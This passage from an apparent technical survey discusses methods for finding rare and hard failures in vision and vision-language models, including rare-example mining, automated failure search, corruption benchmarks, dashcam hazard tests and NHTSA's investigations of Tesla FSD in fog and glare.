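The top three causes account for 16 of the 23 mentions. Cabrera and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that Deblinder can bring out "the most prevalent patterns" in a set of reports. That seems right, and the tool's design encourages the overlap. Eight of the ten developers got their ideas from the map, where the most common phrases are the biggest. They were all looking at the same map, so the seven mentions of thin rims aren't seven independent discoveries. Developers were also limited to two or three hypotheses each, so if all of them had noticed shadows but considered them the fourth most important cause, nobody would have named them.

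### Causes that only one person named

A cause that only one developer named could be rare in the reports. Suppose two of the 163 reports mention glasses in an odd position and each developer reads 20 reports at random. Each developer would have a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the two, so only two or three of the ten would see the idea. If 40 reports mentioned thin rims, practically every developer would see one. The number of causes that only one person named can also help estimate how many causes nobody named.

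It could also be common but hard to see. A faint shadow across the eyes is easy to overlook in a small portrait, especially if the person is wearing tinted lenses, which offer a more obvious explanation. Workers may also describe the same shadow as "bad lighting" or "dark face", leaving several small phrases on the map instead of one large one. Because the table counts developers rather than errors, a cause near the bottom may be responsible for more failures than one above it.

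A worker's explanation could also be wrong. Nobody can tell from a portrait that a model has confused eyebrows with frames, because that is a guess about how the model works. Causes that many workers report may be wrong too. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of several reports that blame clear glasses when everyone in those portraits happens to be wearing their glasses low on the nose. The model might also be right about most people with clear glasses, which the workers couldn't know because they only saw its mistakes. Johnson and colleagues checked descriptions on other images and found that many convincing ones failed.

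Deblinder gives developers two ways to check a hypothesis about what causes an error. They can search the photo-sharing site Flickr for new pictures that fit the hypothesis and see how often the model gets them wrong. They can also edit a picture, for example by darkening a pair of clear frames, and see whether the model's answer changes. Editing is particularly useful for rare causes because it doesn't require many examples. A developer who suspects that oddly positioned glasses cause errors could move the glasses up to the forehead in a portrait that the model gets right, although a clumsy edit might itself confuse the model.

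Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the model on 673 new pictures chosen to match the most common hypotheses, mainly people with clear glasses or partly covered faces. At almost every training set size they tried, this improved the model more than adding 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses. The result supports the popular hypotheses as a group, but it doesn't test the ones about eyebrows, shadows or odd positions, because the researchers didn't collect pictures for those.

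A crowd of people who use the model might find more rare failures. Cabrera and colleagues imagine a passport-photo kiosk that lets travellers report when it is wrong about whether they are wearing glasses. A traveller with very unusual glasses would discover the failure without searching for it, even if no test set contained a similar picture. But this only works when the people affected can see the model's answer, and the man under the pipe probably doesn't know that a camera has missed him.

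## Automatic search, and the difference between rare and hard

Software can look for unusual images without anyone imagining them first. The simplest approach is to collect the images a detector does worst on. But many of those are difficult rather than unusual, and adding them to the training data may do little good. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tested this at Waymo in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*.

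They make the first section's distinction between rare and hard. A car 70 metres away behind a hedge is hard, while a flatbed trailer in plain view is rare if the detector has learned from few of them. More examples should reduce the errors on trailers, which come from epistemic uncertainty, but shouldn't help much with the car behind the hedge, where the uncertainty is aleatoric, or inherent in the situation.

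### Two scores for rarity

The detector in this study works on lidar data and draws three-dimensional boxes around vehicles. The first score measures how unusual a vehicle looks to the detector. Jiang and colleagues take the numbers that the detector computes for each object it has boxed and compress them to ten. They then fit a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how densely objects are packed around any point in this ten-dimensional space. Ordinary cars sit in crowded regions, and a truck's loading ramp sits almost alone. If x is an object's position and p(x) is the density there, then

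rarity = −log p(x).

The second score is the variance of the confidence scores that five detectors give an object, with a miss counting as zero. The detectors have the same design but different random starting values. If four detectors give a truck 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the variance is 0.13. If all five give it 0.5, the variance is zero.

Detectors' outputs differ for both rare and hard objects, so the researchers remove the hard ones by keeping only objects that returned more than 200 laser points and lie within 50 metres. Neither score covers an object that every detector missed.

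### What 3% more labels bought

Jiang and colleagues started with full labels for 10% of Waymo's training footage and treated the rest as unlabelled. Each method then chose 1,268 tracks for people to label, about 3% of those remaining. A track is one object followed from frame to frame, so a truck in view for ten seconds counts as one track. The researchers used vehicles longer than seven metres as a proxy for rare ones.

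The table below, from Jiang and colleagues, gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. In every row, the detector's own output supplied the labels that people hadn't.

| How the extra tracks were chosen | Large vehicles among them | Precision, all vehicles | Precision, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tracks | – | 0.854 | 0.350 |
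| At random | 2.6% | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Worst errors, found with the true labels | – | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Disagreement, hard objects included | 13.7% | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 0.882 | 0.483 |

Using ground-truth labels to choose the detector's worst errors worked no better than choosing at random. Selection by unfiltered disagreement included about 174 large vehicles, compared with 33 in the random selection, yet precision on large vehicles barely changed. Many of those 174 were presumably far away or partly hidden.

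The results may slightly overstate how much the filter helps, because larger vehicles return more laser points and so pass it more easily. But the density score found even more large vehicles without any filter.

The best result came from combining density, the filter and a stronger model that labelled the remaining tracks automatically. Precision on large vehicles reached 0.571, a 36% gain over the 0.419 reached when the stronger model did all the extra labelling. The abstract gives the gain as 30.97%, which matches a baseline of 0.436 that appears elsewhere in the paper. With 6% extra labels instead of 3%, the detector scored 0.612, about the same as the 0.602 for a detector trained with everything labelled.

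On the 5% of vehicles with the lowest density, and with a stricter standard for placing the box, the detector with 6% extra labels still scored lower than the fully labelled one, at 0.126 against 0.178. For the rarest 5% of pedestrians, choosing 10% extra tracks by rarity gave 0.060, against 0.038 for random choice and 0.111 with full labels. Labelling errors may explain some of the gap, because the "rarest" objects included a few that people had labelled wrongly, and a detector that gets those right loses points.

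The experiment shows that hard objects were a poor use of the labelling budget. It doesn't rule out better detection of hard objects, because the researchers reported results by vehicle size and not separately for distant or hidden vehicles. It also tested lidar detectors from 2022 that processed one frame at a time. A car behind a hedge may be in full view half a second later, so an object that is hard for a single-frame detector can be easy for one that uses several frames.

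### Is low light rare or hard?

A dim frame can be rare, hard, or both. An evening street is rare for a model trained only on daytime streets, even if a person can see everything in it. Adding evening pictures to the training data should help. If a frame is so dark that a worker's pixels match the wall behind him, it is hard because the information is missing, and a building firm would need a lamp or a different sensor.

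Noisy backgrounds can also be either rare or hard. If the training pictures came from tidy sites, scaffolding and netting are under-represented, and adding cluttered pictures should help. More pictures may not help when an orange vest blends into orange netting and a pole hides the rest of the worker.

A tester can find out which problem is larger by adding matched training data:

1. Set aside some dim frames for testing, from sites and days that won't appear in training.
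2. Add other dim frames to the training data in growing amounts, and retrain each time.
3. Retrain separately with the same number of ordinary frames, since any new data might help.
4. Compare failure rates on the frames set aside.

In an invented example, a model fails on 15% of dim frames. Adding 1,000 dim frames to the training data lowers the failure rate to 7%, and adding either 2,000 or 4,000 lowers it to 6%. Adding 4,000 ordinary frames instead lowers it only to 14%, so about eight points of the original error came from a shortage of dim frames.

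The last 6% may be hard, but the flat curve doesn't prove it. The added frames might lack some rarer combination, such as people crouching in the dark, or the model might be too small to learn more. The tester can show the remaining failures to people, one frame at a time. If they can't find the worker either, the frame probably doesn't contain enough information.

Gao and colleagues ran something close to this test when they retrained a classifier on the failures found with AdaVision and, separately, on generic pictures. The failure pictures helped about twice as much as the generic ones, which means many of those failures were rare rather than hard. The test is harder to run on the man under the pipe, because nobody has a thousand such pictures. A firm could ask volunteers to lie under pipes at several sites, which would at least show whether fifty pictures make a difference.

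### Counting words to find rare scenes

The density score depends on the features the detector has learned. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate signal from a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words.

Their method prompts the model to describe any uncommon vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in a scene. A language model reduces the description to keywords, and the software counts how often each keyword appears across the collection. A scene's rarity depends on its least common keyword. Suppose a frame has the keywords "car", found in 90,000 frames, "pedestrian", found in 60,000, and "cement mixer", found in 40. The frame's score is based on the 40. Averaging the three counts would give about 50,000, and the frame would look no rarer than one whose keywords were all fairly common.

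Ye and colleagues counted keywords rather than asking the model which scenes are rare, because what a model rates as unusual may not be rare in the collection. Counting also limits the effect of false descriptions. The model sometimes described a dog in a busy street that had none, but it did so often enough that "dog" became a common keyword and did not make those scenes look rare.

They repeated Waymo's setup, with a different detector and 3% extra data. The figures are average precision out of 100.

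| Objects | Disagreement among five detectors | VLMine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Vehicles of 8 m or more | 27.1 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Vehicles of 10 m or more | 16.7 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Pedestrians of 1.4 m or less | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Pedestrians of 1.2 m or less | 10.4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The software combines the two scores by first picking every scene that no other scene beats, where beating means scoring at least as high on both and higher on one. It then removes those scenes and repeats the process. This method helped most with short pedestrians, many of whom are presumably children. Large vehicles tended to get high disagreement scores, while the keywords also caught unusual objects of ordinary size, such as a detached trailer.

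In its comparison with Waymo's work, *VLMine* calls the baseline "D-REM", Waymo's name for the density score, but the method it describes is the disagreement score. We therefore can't tell from these results whether keywords work better than the density score.

Because the method counts keywords separately, it can also miss scenes that are unusual only in how their keywords combine. "Worker" and "pipe" are both common in descriptions of building sites, so the man under the pipe will look ordinary unless the description includes something like "lying down".

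### Betting on groups of images

Rarity scores find unusual images, whether or not the model gets them wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead search for errors, especially those the model makes with high confidence. They start with every image the model has put in one class with a confidence above 0.65, and sort these into groups with similar features and confidence. The software must then select which group a person should check next.

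This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each group is a machine. The software draws one image from every group, and a person labels it. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest value of

average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty.

In the image experiment, the reward was 0.8 for a confident error and -0.2 for a correct answer. The bonus is larger for groups that the person has hardly checked, so an unlucky first draw doesn't rule a group out. Past rewards also count for less as fewer unchecked items remain in a group, since errors already found can't turn up again.

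Lakkaraju and colleagues tried this on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, half for training and half for testing. They removed every dog that wasn't black and every black cat from the training half. The search soon picked more often from a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs than from a group of white cats, and it stopped picking chihuahuas only when none were left. With a budget of 20% of the images, it did better than random choice and than checking the least confident answers first. It also beat two methods that looked for the pictures least like the training data, although the bandit search never saw that data.

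All this depends on errors clustering. They were bound to cluster in the cat and dog pictures, because the researchers had removed whole groups from the training data. But errors also clustered when a model trained on electronics reviews was tested on book reviews, even though nobody had deliberately removed groups from that training data.

The missing dogs were rare in the training data but common in the pool, so finding one chihuahua helped the search find others. A building firm could search the frames confidently labelled "no worker" in the same way. But if the man under the pipe appeared in only one of the 400 frames in his group, the first draw would have a 0.25% chance of finding him, and drawing any other frame would suggest that the group was safe.

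### Models that search for failures

Newer systems create their own tests. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) describes software that renders pictures of a car's interior and asks a model what is in them. The software can change the driver's build and expression, the seat belt, luggage, baby seat, interior lights and brightness outside.

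The search keeps scenes that the model describes badly, changes a feature of one or mixes two, and tests the results. It also favors scenes that differ from earlier ones. In the score, answers about things like seat belts and children count twice as much as answers about cola cans. A score of 0.8 or less means, roughly, that the model got at least two of the more important answers wrong. The table compares this search with randomly generated scenes.

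| Model tested | Any error: random | Any error: guided | Score 0.8 or less: random | Score 0.8 or less: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7% | 88.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.2% | 60.0% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| BMW prototype | 37.2% | 66.5% | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

Guided search found more failures than random search, but not many more kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped the failed scenes by appearance, both searches reached nearly the same share of the groups, between 95% and 100% for every model. The charts in the Sprite study similarly added far more images than patterns. Guided search did reach more groups when the models had to write free descriptions. For Gemini, random search reached 24% of the groups and guided search reached 86%, though guided search also had more failures to sort into groups.

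Rendering removes one obstacle to finding rare scenes. An unbelted driver holding a phone in the dark beside a rear-facing baby seat is rare on the road, but takes no more effort to render than an ordinary driver. The search can still only combine features from a list that people wrote, so it will never produce a scene with something they left out, such as a dog on the driver's lap.

The researchers also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll. For 89% of the individual answers, the lighter BMW prototype was either right about both the rendered and the real picture or wrong about both. That figure includes answers that were right for both pictures, so it isn't the share of failures that recurred in the real car.

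In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) use a large model to test a small one meant for phones. They start with what they call passive mining, in which the small model answers every question in its training pool and they keep the questions it gets wrong, provided the recorded answer is reliable. This can only find failures on questions somebody has already written.

In active discovery, the large model looks at an image and writes up to four new questions aimed at the small model's known weaknesses. The small model answers, and the large model grades the answers with the image in view. After each round of 21 images, the large model rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses, which guides the next round. The search samples more often from image sources on which the small model has been failing, but part of the weighting stays uniform so that it continues to sample from other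 sources.

People supplied the first 13 entries after studying the small model's errors. Over 300 rounds, the large model added 24 more, in categories that included refusals and miscounting in cluttered scenes. The small model failed, at least partly, on 78.3% of the 17,811 graded questions. Broad problems such as describing things that weren't there turned up in the first round, but misreading stem-and-leaf plots didn't turn up until round 41. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a question-writing model that learned by trial and error also exploited basic weaknesses first and found some newer ones later in training. Neither paper measured how common each weakness was, but this order would be expected if the weaknesses found earlier were more common.

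All 24 new entries had appeared by round 51, and another 10,872 graded questions added none. Hashmi and colleagues take this to mean that the catalogue was complete enough to act on. It is weaker evidence that no rare failures remained. The large model received only the 40 most recent failures when it updated the catalogue, and each round produced about 46. A type that made up one in 500 failures would appear about once every eleven rounds, usually alone. The search also dropped one of the human entries, on geometry and multi-step mathematics, without testing it with targeted questions, so nobody knows whether that weakness was real.

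Training the small model on data that targeted the discovered weaknesses raised its score on reading documents from 70.9 to 72.5, while training on the same amount of randomly chosen data lowered it to 70.3. Scores for perception, reasoning and following instructions barely changed. Since random data didn't help, some of the document errors probably came from a shortage of suitable examples. But the large model also helped write the new training material, which may account for part of the gain.

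### People and software compared

There is little direct evidence on whether people or automatic search finds more failures. Gao and colleagues found that topics from people using AdaVision exposed far more failures than descriptions from Domino, but Domino only groups existing errors and can't invent a test. The 24 new entries in *VisionPsy-Nano* came from a model that started with 13 entries from people and had 300 rounds to improve on them. None of these studies gave people and a current model the same pool and amount of time, then counted the rare failures each found.

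Software takes much less time per test than a person does. At ten seconds per answer, a person would take about 49 hours to grade the answers to those 17,811 questions. Rebuilding the car scenes by hand took up to six hours, or nearly seven minutes per scene. Rendering also takes work, since somebody must first model the car, the people and the luggage.

People's main advantage is that they can look beyond the available images and descriptions. A tester who has worked on a building site may know that fitters lie under pipes, even if no description or feature list includes it. A large model trained on many unusual situations may well suggest this case too, but it can test the vision model only on images it has, unless it can also generate or retrieve new ones.

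Judging becomes the bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct answers. If the tested model is wrong 78% of the time, hardly any of the reported failures are false. If it is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 answers contain 10 real failures, and the judge adds about 50 false ones that someone has to separate from the real ones. Rendered scenes avoid this problem for simple questions, because the scene's settings specify whether the driver is wearing a seat belt.

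A judge can also share the tested model's blind spots, just as two detectors can. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue omits failures their large model can't detect, and they suggest using several judges. People can also check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, of which there were 3,870 in that run. If they rechecked 300 and found six wrong, the judge would have missed about 77 failures in all, and the six would show what kinds of failure it misses.

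## Common conditions and rare cases in benchmarks and on the road

Software can instantly make a clear photograph foggy, blurred or dim, so a tester can turn a few hundred labelled pictures into thousands of test images for a common condition. An unusual scene takes more work, because someone has to find a picture of it, stage it or render it. Test sets for common conditions and for rare cases are therefore very different, and their scores need to be interpreted differently.

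### Damaging good pictures

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of common conditions called Bench-C. It damages the images in multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption, including blur, noise, bad weather, changes in brightness and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. The question and the options stay the same, so any change in a model's answer comes from the damage.

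They began with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and kept those on which damage made small models change their answers. To measure this, they recorded a model's answers at the five severities of one corruption and calculated

G = [K ÷ (K − 1)] × (1 − Σπₖ²),

where K is the number of options and πₖ is the share of the five answers that went to option k. If the model always gives the same answer, G is 0. If it picks one of four options three times and another one twice, G is 0.64.

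Sui and colleagues dropped the 2,250 questions on which at least one of three small models gave answers that never varied with the severity of the corruption. From the rest, they chose 849 questions on which the answers varied a lot or which differed from those already chosen. Applying 19 corruptions at five severities to each question produced 80,655 damaged versions.

This selection removes steady errors, much as Sprite's timeline hides them. If a small model gives the same wrong answer at every severity, G is 0 and the selection excludes the question. The selection also left the test with more maps, charts and web pages and fewer driving scenes. Sui and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as an estimate of how often such failures occur naturally.

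All 13 models tested were less accurate on damaged images, with average drops of 4.0 to 11.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most, falling from 66.7% on clean images to 55.2% on damaged ones, but it was the most accurate model on both. Ranking the models only by the size of the drop would therefore put the most accurate one last.

The average drop also understates how many answers changed. Damage turned 12.0% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by about 7 points although nearly 17% of answers had switched between right and wrong. Sui and colleagues don't regard most of the corrections as real improvements, because heavier damage moved more wrong answers towards the right option while also making more right answers wrong. Guessing would produce some of these corrections, since a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes pick the right one.

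Sui and colleagues also looked for damage that leaves the answer unchanged. If a model's confidence in a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, accuracy is the same but the answer is closer to changing. They emphasize this "silent degradation", but on average it was slight. For answers that stayed right, the gap between confidence and correctness grew by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models seem to lose less accuracy on damaged images when the images weren't selected for their sensitivity to damage. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 images that two models had both handled correctly, and each model's accuracy fell by three points. In Bench-C, damaging the images turned 23% of correct answers wrong. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because Erol also used a single, moderate blur and scored answers leniently.

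The 13 models in the main Bench-C experiment are open and well behind the best models of late 2026, which may handle corrupted images better. The test also applies only one corruption at a time. A wet street at night combines darkness, reflections and drops on the lens, and a model that handles each separately could still fail when they occur together.

### Looking at every picture

In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of rare things from real images. They combined 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets, and annotators searched every image for 90 rare categories, including wheelbarrows, people on crutches, horse-drawn carriages, statues of elephants and road signs temporarily covered or crossed out.

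The work took eight months. Annotators spent more than a minute per image on average, or over 7,000 hours in total, and drew more than 513,000 boxes. Each image had at least two reviews.

Embacher and colleagues define rarity by how often something appears in driving footage, so dogs and cats count as rare. The 30 rarest categories each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50. At 0.05%, the man under the pipe would appear in about 172 of these images.

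Most collections of road corner cases avoid this labour by selecting promising scenes first. CODA, for example, draws on three driving datasets, and unusual objects are often about ten times as frequent in it as in SearchAD. The higher frequency suits a tester who wants many examples, but it makes searching look easier than it is. Any odd scene that the selection method overlooks is also left out, because no person sees it.

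In SearchAD, a person viewed every frame but had a fixed list of things to look for, so an annotator who noticed a sofa in the road had no label for it. The list includes fog and snow, which are rare in these datasets but common in some places where people drive.

The dataset is mainly for testing image-search software. For a category shown in 50 images, one measure is the percentage of the software's top 50 results that show it. The best method averaged 17.9%, or about nine out of 50. That is close to the one in five assumed earlier for a text query about the man under the pipe, but many categories in the average are less rare than he is.

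The software did best on whole-scene categories such as fog, snow and tunnels, with a top average precision of 26.0%, compared with 4.1% for rare signs. Size probably explains part of the gap, because fog fills the frame, while a typical wheelbarrow or office chair occupies a patch smaller than 28 by 28 pixels. So even when a collection contains both kinds of image, a tester who searches by text will tend to find the broad conditions first. Those results may still be wrong, as one method returned pictures taken through a dirty windscreen for the query "fog".

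If no collection contains the scene, people can stage it, as Sorokin and colleagues did in a real car.

### Asking about hazards without a hint

Manalu and colleagues built DashBench, a dashcam benchmark that tests whether a model can explain what is going wrong on the road. They took every clip without a collision from the accident collection MM-AU and added 314 more from RoadSocial, a set of road videos from social media. They then added about as many collision clips, drawn from 46 categories. A language model helped sort the RoadSocial videos by their tags, and people checked that the hazard was visible. Five annotators spent four months on the selection.

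Manalu and colleagues gave each model 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip. The clips averaged 7.7 seconds, and they kept only those in which a person could identify the hazard from the same 16 frames. They gave each model five prompts and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference description on the cause of the event, who was responsible and when it happened. A language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed almost perfectly with people's on a sample.

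The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two closed models and the best of the open ones.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL (235B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unusual? | 20.0 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| What is dangerous? | 36.9 | 35.3 | 20.2 |
| Describe the frames in detail | 31.2 | 29.8 | 16.8 |
| Is anything unusual or dangerous, and why? | 46.5 | 39.6 | 25.9 |
| Here is what a corner case is; find any and describe it | 39.2 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
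| Average | 34.8 | 34.4 | 20.7 |

None of the 25 models scored above 50% on any prompt or above 35% on average. Seven of them had extra training on driving data, and the best of those averaged 10%.

For the fourth prompt, models also had to answer true or false. GPT-5 correctly reported an event in 97.8% of the clips but explained it correctly in fewer than half. Every clip contains an event, so a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. Because the benchmark includes no ordinary driving, it also can't measure how often these models would raise a false alarm.

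The third prompt is the only one that doesn't hint at anything unusual, and 21 of the 25 models did worst on it. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on being told what to look for. A model can accurately answer a request for a description by mentioning only the road, the weather and the parked cars, while a question about danger prompts it to look for hazards. But when asked what was unusual or dangerous, some models described vehicles that weren't there.

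A model could score low even if it detected the hazard. It might register a car drifting out of its lane but leave it out of the description, especially as the instructions encouraged short answers. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 11 points higher when simply describing the scene than when asked what was unusual, so a hint can lower a score. But whatever the reason for an omission, a system meant to narrate the road for a passenger has to mention hazards unprompted.

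When Manalu and colleagues repeated the test with all 16 frames taken from the hazard itself, GPT-5's average rose by only 3.8 points and Gemini's by 4.3. They ran this version because the hazard took up less than half the running time in 823 clips, so the original frames might also have shown too little of it. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the question of what was unusual, perhaps because the new frames left out the ordinary driving needed for comparison.

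GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash were the strongest models in this study, and their developers have since released much better ones. Nobody has published DashBench scores for the newer models, so the 50% ceiling applies to an earlier generation.

### Easy questions that models got wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, usually made by an image generator.

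Kelly and colleagues ran five models four times each on every question they wrote, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and kept only those that also made at least one model fail. Finally, they gave each original question to four people and kept the questions that at least three answered correctly.

The best five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, or sixteen times without a mistake. They had six answers to every question. If c of the six are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is

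C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying the results for the four related questions gives the consistency score. Suppose a model always gets three of them right and gets the fourth right five times out of six. It has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of 33%.

The top five models averaged 86% on consistency. If their mistakes had been random, a model with 97% accuracy would have given sixteen right answers in a row only about 61% of the time, so the mistakes must have been concentrated in particular questions. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant received 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three received 11 in total. A tester who had tried only those three would have concluded that models could do this task.

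Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers from the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed almost the same share to perception. The share also depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which had images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but only 3 on vision.

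None of these scores estimates how reliable a model is on easy questions in general, because the tests exclude questions that no model got wrong. A model that always answered 9,500 of 10,000 easy questions correctly and got 90% of the other 500 right would be 99.5% accurate overall, but it would score 90% on a test of only those 500.

Some questions, though, get in by bad luck. If five models each have a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on any try, they have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 tries in total. The question then counts as a model failure, though all five will probably get it right next time. A company that tests a model on that model's past failures will therefore see an improvement even if it has changed nothing.

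Selecting questions that models failed also makes the test reflect those models' weaknesses. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so none of the questions were chosen to make those sixteen fail. But the test may miss weaknesses that are new in GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer. Its 97.8% could therefore understate its accuracy in everyday use or overstate its accuracy on the kinds of image it handles worst.

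### Fog and glare on American roads

Fog and low sun are among the easiest test conditions to think of. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in them. The system drives the car but requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA had reports of four crashes in reduced visibility.

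On 18 March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). The number of crashes had grown to nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA was checking six more (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*). Tesla had developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine (CBT News, *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*).

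NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in a letter of 2 July 2026. There appears to have been no recall or decision to close the investigation by early December, more than two years after it began. Tesla may have improved the system in the meantime, but NHTSA hasn't declared the problem solved.

This failure was evidently easier to find than to fix. Glare can wipe out part of a camera's image, which makes the scene difficult as well as rare. Tesla's cars once had radar too, but the system now relies on cameras alone, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. A car with only cameras has to detect when its view is obscured, then slow down or alert the driver.

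According to its opening document, NHTSA is examining whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time to respond. A crash in fog could happen because the vision model missed the car ahead, the software didn't recognise that the view had deteriorated, or the driver overlooked a warning. The investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). If a driver missed a silent yellow warning, the display is at least partly the cause.

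The nine crashes don't give a failure rate either, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in fog or glare. Electrek also notes that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes.

The public often learns even less about individual crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but details were blacked out. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found details blacked out in federal records of three more deaths. "Engaged" means that the software was on, but the cause could have been a vision error, a bad steering decision or a driver who intervened too late. To distinguish between these, an investigator would need the camera images, what the model detected in them, the path the software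 planned and the warnings it gave.

### A complaint about school zones

Official cases about unusual scenes are harder to find. One that comes close concerns school zones, which are ordinary places where a lower speed limit applies only at certain times. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The petition, which came with links to three videos, concerns about 1,000 vehicles and reports no crashes. At that point, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant the request for an investigation.

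Even if the videos show a taxi speeding, the vision model may not be to blame. The model might have missed the sign, or read it but not recognised that the limit was in force. But the software could also have relied on an outdated map or matched the speed of surrounding traffic. Each of these causes would need a different repair, but they would all look the same from the pavement.

Many cars drive through fog and glare, so these conditions produce groups of similar crashes for NHTSA to investigate. A crash caused by an odd scene may not resemble any other crash in the records. NHTSA learned of the school-zone case another way, from someone who had collected videos and sent them in.

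## How to judge what an evaluation set covers

An evaluation set can fall short in three ways. It may leave out conditions in which the model will be used, such as night. It may include those conditions but have no examples of some types of failure. Or it may have examples of every relevant condition and type of failure, but too few of each to measure a failure rate. "Coverage" can refer to any of these, so a set can have good coverage in one sense and poor coverage in another.

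| Evaluation set | Conditions of use | Error patterns | Images per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random frames from a building firm's cameras | Present in the right proportions | Mostly common ones | About 200 in low light, one of the man under the pipe |
| Failures that testers found by searching the web | Present in unknown proportions | Many, some of them odd | Perhaps ten, all picked because the model failed |
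| Bench-C's damaged pictures | Mostly absent | 19 kinds of damage | 4,245 for each kind, made from 849 questions |

The random frames give a fair overall score, but the firm can't use them to measure how often its detector misses people who are lying down. The web failures show that a weakness exists, but not how often the model fails. Bench-C has plenty of images for each kind of damage, though a tester learns less from five versions of one picture than from five different pictures.

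To check the conditions, a tester first has to list them. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the share of deployment that falls under conditions with too few examples in a dataset:

B(τ) = ΣP(x), summed over every condition x with fewer than τ examples.

The blind spot of an evaluation set is the sum of P(x) over the conditions with too few examples, where P(x) is how often condition x occurs in use. Suppose a road dataset has 500 night images, eight in snow and four in fog, and that snow makes up 3% of driving and fog 2%. If the minimum is ten examples, both conditions fall short and the blind spot is 5%.

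The result depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the conditions. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 five-second recordings, from sensors that people wore during activities such as walking, at different levels of detail. Sorting by activity gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity gave 78. With an even finer division, about 95% of the recordings fell into categories with fewer than five examples. So did about 95% of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

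This agreement, which Pal and colleagues take as evidence that the method works across fields, may reflect how they sorted the data. Any dataset would reach 100% if each recording had its own category. Broad categories, on the other hand, can hide a missing combination, such as the black animal in fog at night.

### How many images a slice needs

Suppose the building firm collects 30 pictures of people lying down, and its detector finds everyone. Its failure rate on such pictures could still be nearly 10%. A detector that fails on 9.5% of them has about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right, since (1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05.

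A shortcut known as the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about

3 ÷ n.

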